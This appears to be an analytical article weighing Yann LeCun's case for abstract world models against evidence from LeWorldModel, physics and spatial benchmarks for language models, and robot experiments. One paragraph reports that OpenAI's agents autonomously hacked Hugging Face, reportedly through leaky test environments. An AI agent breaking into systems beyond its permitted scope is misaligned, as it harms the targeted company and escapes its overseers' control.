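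A large number of possible outcomes does not by itself rule out prediction. A passage of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, but language models can handle this because they predict one token at a time. A model can also predict video one small square at a time. LeCun says people have tried this and "it doesn't work that well", because so much of what happens next cannot be determined from the input.

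Another reason in his slides is that pixel predictions come out blurry. Suppose a car at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right. A model that has to output one picture, and is trained to minimize the squared error in each pixel, does best by drawing a faint car on both roads. A JEPA can avoid this if its encoder leaves the unpredictable part out of its representation. Generative models can also avoid the blur, as the slides mention, by picking one possible future at random and showing a sharp car on one road.

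LeWorldModel hardly tests the advantage LeCun claims for a JEPA, which is that it can ignore details it can't predict. Its loss is also a squared error, so it too would predict an average if its vectors recorded an unpredictable detail, such as which way a car went. In its simulators, the next frame follows almost entirely from the current one and the actions, so the encoder has little unpredictable detail to leave out. A test would need distractions such as moving leaves or flickering light, which a pixel predictor has to model and a JEPA can ignore.

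The preprint includes one relevant result, which is that success on Push-T dropped when the training loss also included image reconstruction. Reconstructing every detail can therefore hurt performance, but that version of the model still predicted vectors rather than images. Maes and colleagues discuss several world models that generate images, including Genie and DreamerV4, but did not run any of them for comparison.

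Other developers have continued to build world models that generate what a camera would see. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model trained on text, images, video and 3D data. It generates up to a minute of video at a time, and the company reports that the model performs better with more training compute. The slides' claim that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with continuous, noisy data is, if taken literally, hard to reconcile with models like World Labs'.

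PAN 2, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in November, combines the two approaches. It predicts changes in an internal description of the scene, then turns the result back into video. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the developers do this so that people can check the predictions against what really happens. The university's president, Eric Xing, agrees with LeCun that written knowledge is not enough for practical skills, and compares relying on it to trying to learn to swim from theory. But he disagrees with LeCun about what a world model should produce.

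LeCun argues in his slides that world models should predict the results of actions in an abstract space, rather than act as simulators or video generators. This may be a better design for planning, since a planner that compares hundreds of possible futures saves time if it doesn't have to generate images of them. LeWorldModel took about one second to plan, compared with 47 seconds for DINO-WM, which also predicts abstract representations but much larger ones. The difference in speed is therefore evidence for compact vectors, not against predicting pixels.

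The results support a limited version of the premise: prediction in an abstract space can teach a model some physics, but it does not guarantee understanding. Through this kind of prediction, LeWorldModel learned accurate positions and a usable representation of the effects of actions. However, the Push-T model could not identify which way a coasting object was moving, and most of its plans failed when the floor colour changed.

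### Planning with a world model

LeCun divides agents into two kinds. The first maps a situation directly to an action and cannot predict the action's effects. He puts agents built on language models in this group. The second uses a world model to predict the effects of possible actions and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. LeWorldModel's planner is a simple example of the second kind.

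The system in LeCun's slides would do much more than LeWorldModel. It would measure how close a plan comes to its goal and also apply guardrails, which add a penalty at each step where the predicted state breaks a safety rule. It would also plan at several levels. In his example of a person traveling from an office at New York University to Paris, the top-level plan is to go to the airport, the next is to take a taxi, and the one below that is to walk down to the street. LeWorldModel has no guardrail term and plans at only one level, 25 simulator steps ahead. AMI Labs also wants systems with persistent memory that can do new tasks without training. LeWorldModel's memory is at most three frames, and each copy works in only one environment.

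Later work has reduced some of these limits. *LeWAM*, which Balestriero co-wrote, trains one model both to propose actions and to predict their results. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised planning success from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks with a lot of contact between objects. On long tasks, success rose from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent, so the model still fails more than half the time. It was also competitive on physical robots when imitating demonstrations.

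These results show that planning with a learned world model can work. LeCun's premise that planning requires one is harder to establish. He told Manyika that some systems already combine language models with search, in which the language model generates many candidate answers and a second network rates them and picks the best. He described these systems as no longer pure language models. That qualification preserves his premise but narrows it, because if "language model" means only a system that outputs its first guess, his criticism doesn't apply to many of the systems now in use.

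Agents based on language models can also carry out long sequences of actions on computers. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, mentions that OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked the company Hugging Face in July. LeCun blamed leaky test environments and said the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. A successful break-in is still hard to attribute to a system that cannot pursue a goal over several steps. The agents may have relied on trial and error, which is easier on a computer, where a failed command usually does little harm, than in a kitchen, where a mistake can break a glass.

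LeCun makes a similar distinction himself. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that current systems do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. The premise is therefore most plausible for physical tasks, where an agent cannot try every action and then undo it.

### How well language-based models predict physical events

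Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with five other methods: DINO-WM, PLDM, one that imitates recorded behaviour and two that use reinforcement learning on recorded data. None is a language model, so the preprint can't show that language models lack the abilities tested. Evidence on that question has to come from other tests, and the results from 2026 are mixed.

#### Chain reactions in a still picture

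Language models that accept images can also try to predict what follows an action, which is a world model's task. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 such models on drawings of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. Each model had to predict which of the people in the drawing would die if one of them pushed a ball.

The 854 drawings come in pairs that differ in one measurement, such as the width of a counterweight, and this small difference decides whether one person survives. A model that gives the same answer for both drawings is right about that person half the time. The table gives percentages for the full set.

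| | Everyone's fate right | Both drawings fully right | Deciding person right | Deciding person right, given the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62 | 40 | 75 | 81 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 60 | 39 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 42 | 13 | 59 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 16 | 61 | 85 |
| Always answering "everyone survives" | 25 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Ferrara also investigated why the models failed. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates raised the scores of three Claude models by at most 6 points on a smaller set, so misreading the picture explains little of the failure. Telling the models which step decides the outcome also usually helped little. Most of the strong models scored much higher only when the question included the calculation and the quantities it needs.

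In one pair of drawings, a ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw with spikes under its arm. If the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the ball tips the seesaw and the spikes hit the person below. If the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw stays still. Claude Opus 5.5 got both drawings wrong on its own, but got both right once it had the calculation.

This gives LeCun some support, since a system with a good internal simulation of the scene should not need to be told which calculation to do. But the test is harder than everyday physics, because every pair sits close to a tipping point. The Claude models were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time about the people whose fate did not depend on the changed measurement. Ferrara did not test humans, who might also miss a counterweight that is a quarter of a square wider. The calculation also supplied speeds that a still picture cannot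 show. The two GPT-6 models did much better unaided than GPT-5.6-Sol, so the weakness does not look permanent.

#### Questions about video

In *PhysVista*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on real and AI-generated videos. For prediction, a model saw the start of a video and chose what would happen next. For counterfactuals, it chose what would happen if a condition changed, such as an icy surface becoming a cobbled road. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two recent models and earlier ones from the same companies.

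| | Putting frames in order | Explaining the mechanism | Prediction | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 48.1 | 37.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7 | 77.6 | 46.7 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 48.1 | 33.6 |

The newer models were far better at ordering frames and explaining events, but they improved less at prediction, where GPT-6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.2. Judging by the percentages, there were about 135 prediction questions, so the two models differ by only two answers. This pattern fits LeCun's view that describing events and predicting them are different skills.

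The scores don't measure only an understanding of physics, though. Many wrong options differ from the right one only in degree, such as a ball stopping just before a line instead of on it. Peng and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to help write the counterfactual questions, which people then checked. Gemini answered only 38.7 per cent of them correctly, so some of the difficulty may come from the questions themselves. The published comparison includes no human scores.

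#### Tests on which models beat people

The strongest evidence against LeCun's position comes from spatial questions about scenes after something has moved. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that on questions about relations, such as which of two objects is closer to a third, people scored 87.2 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 94.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 89.5. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are nearby, people scored 71.3 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 85.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 80.6.

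People did worst when the movement changed the answer, often because they failed to update their picture of the scene. The models did well without 3D input or any component built for geometry. This counts against the idea that systems built on language cannot keep track of a changing scene. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the exact gaps between their scores are uncertain. The test covers where things are after a movement, which is easier than predicting the result of a collision or a fall.

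#### Elementary questions and eyesight

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

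In another criticism, LeCun told Manyika that developers train language models on common questions but can never cover the rare ones, so a model that seems brilliant may suddenly look stupid. The drop in scores from single answers to consistent ones shows that this still happens. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months, so it happens less than it did. LeWorldModel is no more reliable by this standard, because its plans rarely succeeded once the floor changed colour.

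Visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports an older, more extreme result. It gave six models 85 visual problems, such as counting regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the 10.6 per cent figure may be out of date.

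LeCun could reasonably cite both results as signs that systems built around language still see poorly. But one of the exam's questions involves counting mugs with no steam rising from them, which requires no physics. Only 16 of the 544 questions cover basic physics, gravity and object permanence, so the high overall score is not much evidence of physical understanding either. In DominoBench, the models mainly struggled to work out the consequences of a scene rather than to see it, and a system could improve at one of these skills while staying poor at the other.

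The preprint's results and the language models' scores so far measure different abilities, but a direct comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could give LeWorldModel and a language model the same Push-T frame and the same 25 actions, then measure how far each one's predicted block position is from the true one. One version of the language model should be trained on the same 20,000 episodes as LeWorldModel.

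### The missing household robot

LeCun's most concrete evidence is what machines still cannot do. In Seoul he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive within hours. The Korea Times quotes him as concluding that there is "a huge gap to fill" between understanding language and understanding the real world.

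The gap between people and machines at physical tasks is real, but its cause is less clear. The learner driver in LeCun's April slides practises for 20 hours, but only after 17 years of life, which is about 68,000 waking hours at the rate he uses for a four-year-old. A fair comparison would give a machine broad experience before its 20 hours of practice. Robots may also fall short because of their hands, sensors or cost, or because even a small error rate is unacceptable in a home or on a road. The absence of a household robot counts against every current method, including JEPAs.

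Robot developers have combined language with physical skill. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model trained first on images and text from the web and then to output a robot's movements as tokens. This is the approach LeCun rejects, except that the model outputs actions instead of words. RT-2 shows that knowledge from language can help control a robot, but not that it is enough for household work.

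Other developers control robots with models that generate video. The company Odyssey trained Odyssey-3 on internet video with written descriptions, recordings of games and physics simulations. Inc. Russia reported Odyssey's claim that an AI based on the model controlled several robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and recovered from failed grasps that the demonstrations did not include. On Physics-IQ Verified, which tests areas such as fluids, solid objects and magnetism, the model averaged 63.4 points over four runs. The company's headline score of 66.1 came from a single run in which a selection method picked one of eight videos for each task.

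If these results hold up, they challenge LeCun's premise about pixels more strongly than any score on a written test does, because they involve acting on real objects. They are weaker evidence against his premise about text, since Odyssey-3 learned from a great deal of video. LeWorldModel's planning results so far are all from simulation, so the better evidence from robots for LeCun's side comes from *LeWAM* and V-JEPA 2.
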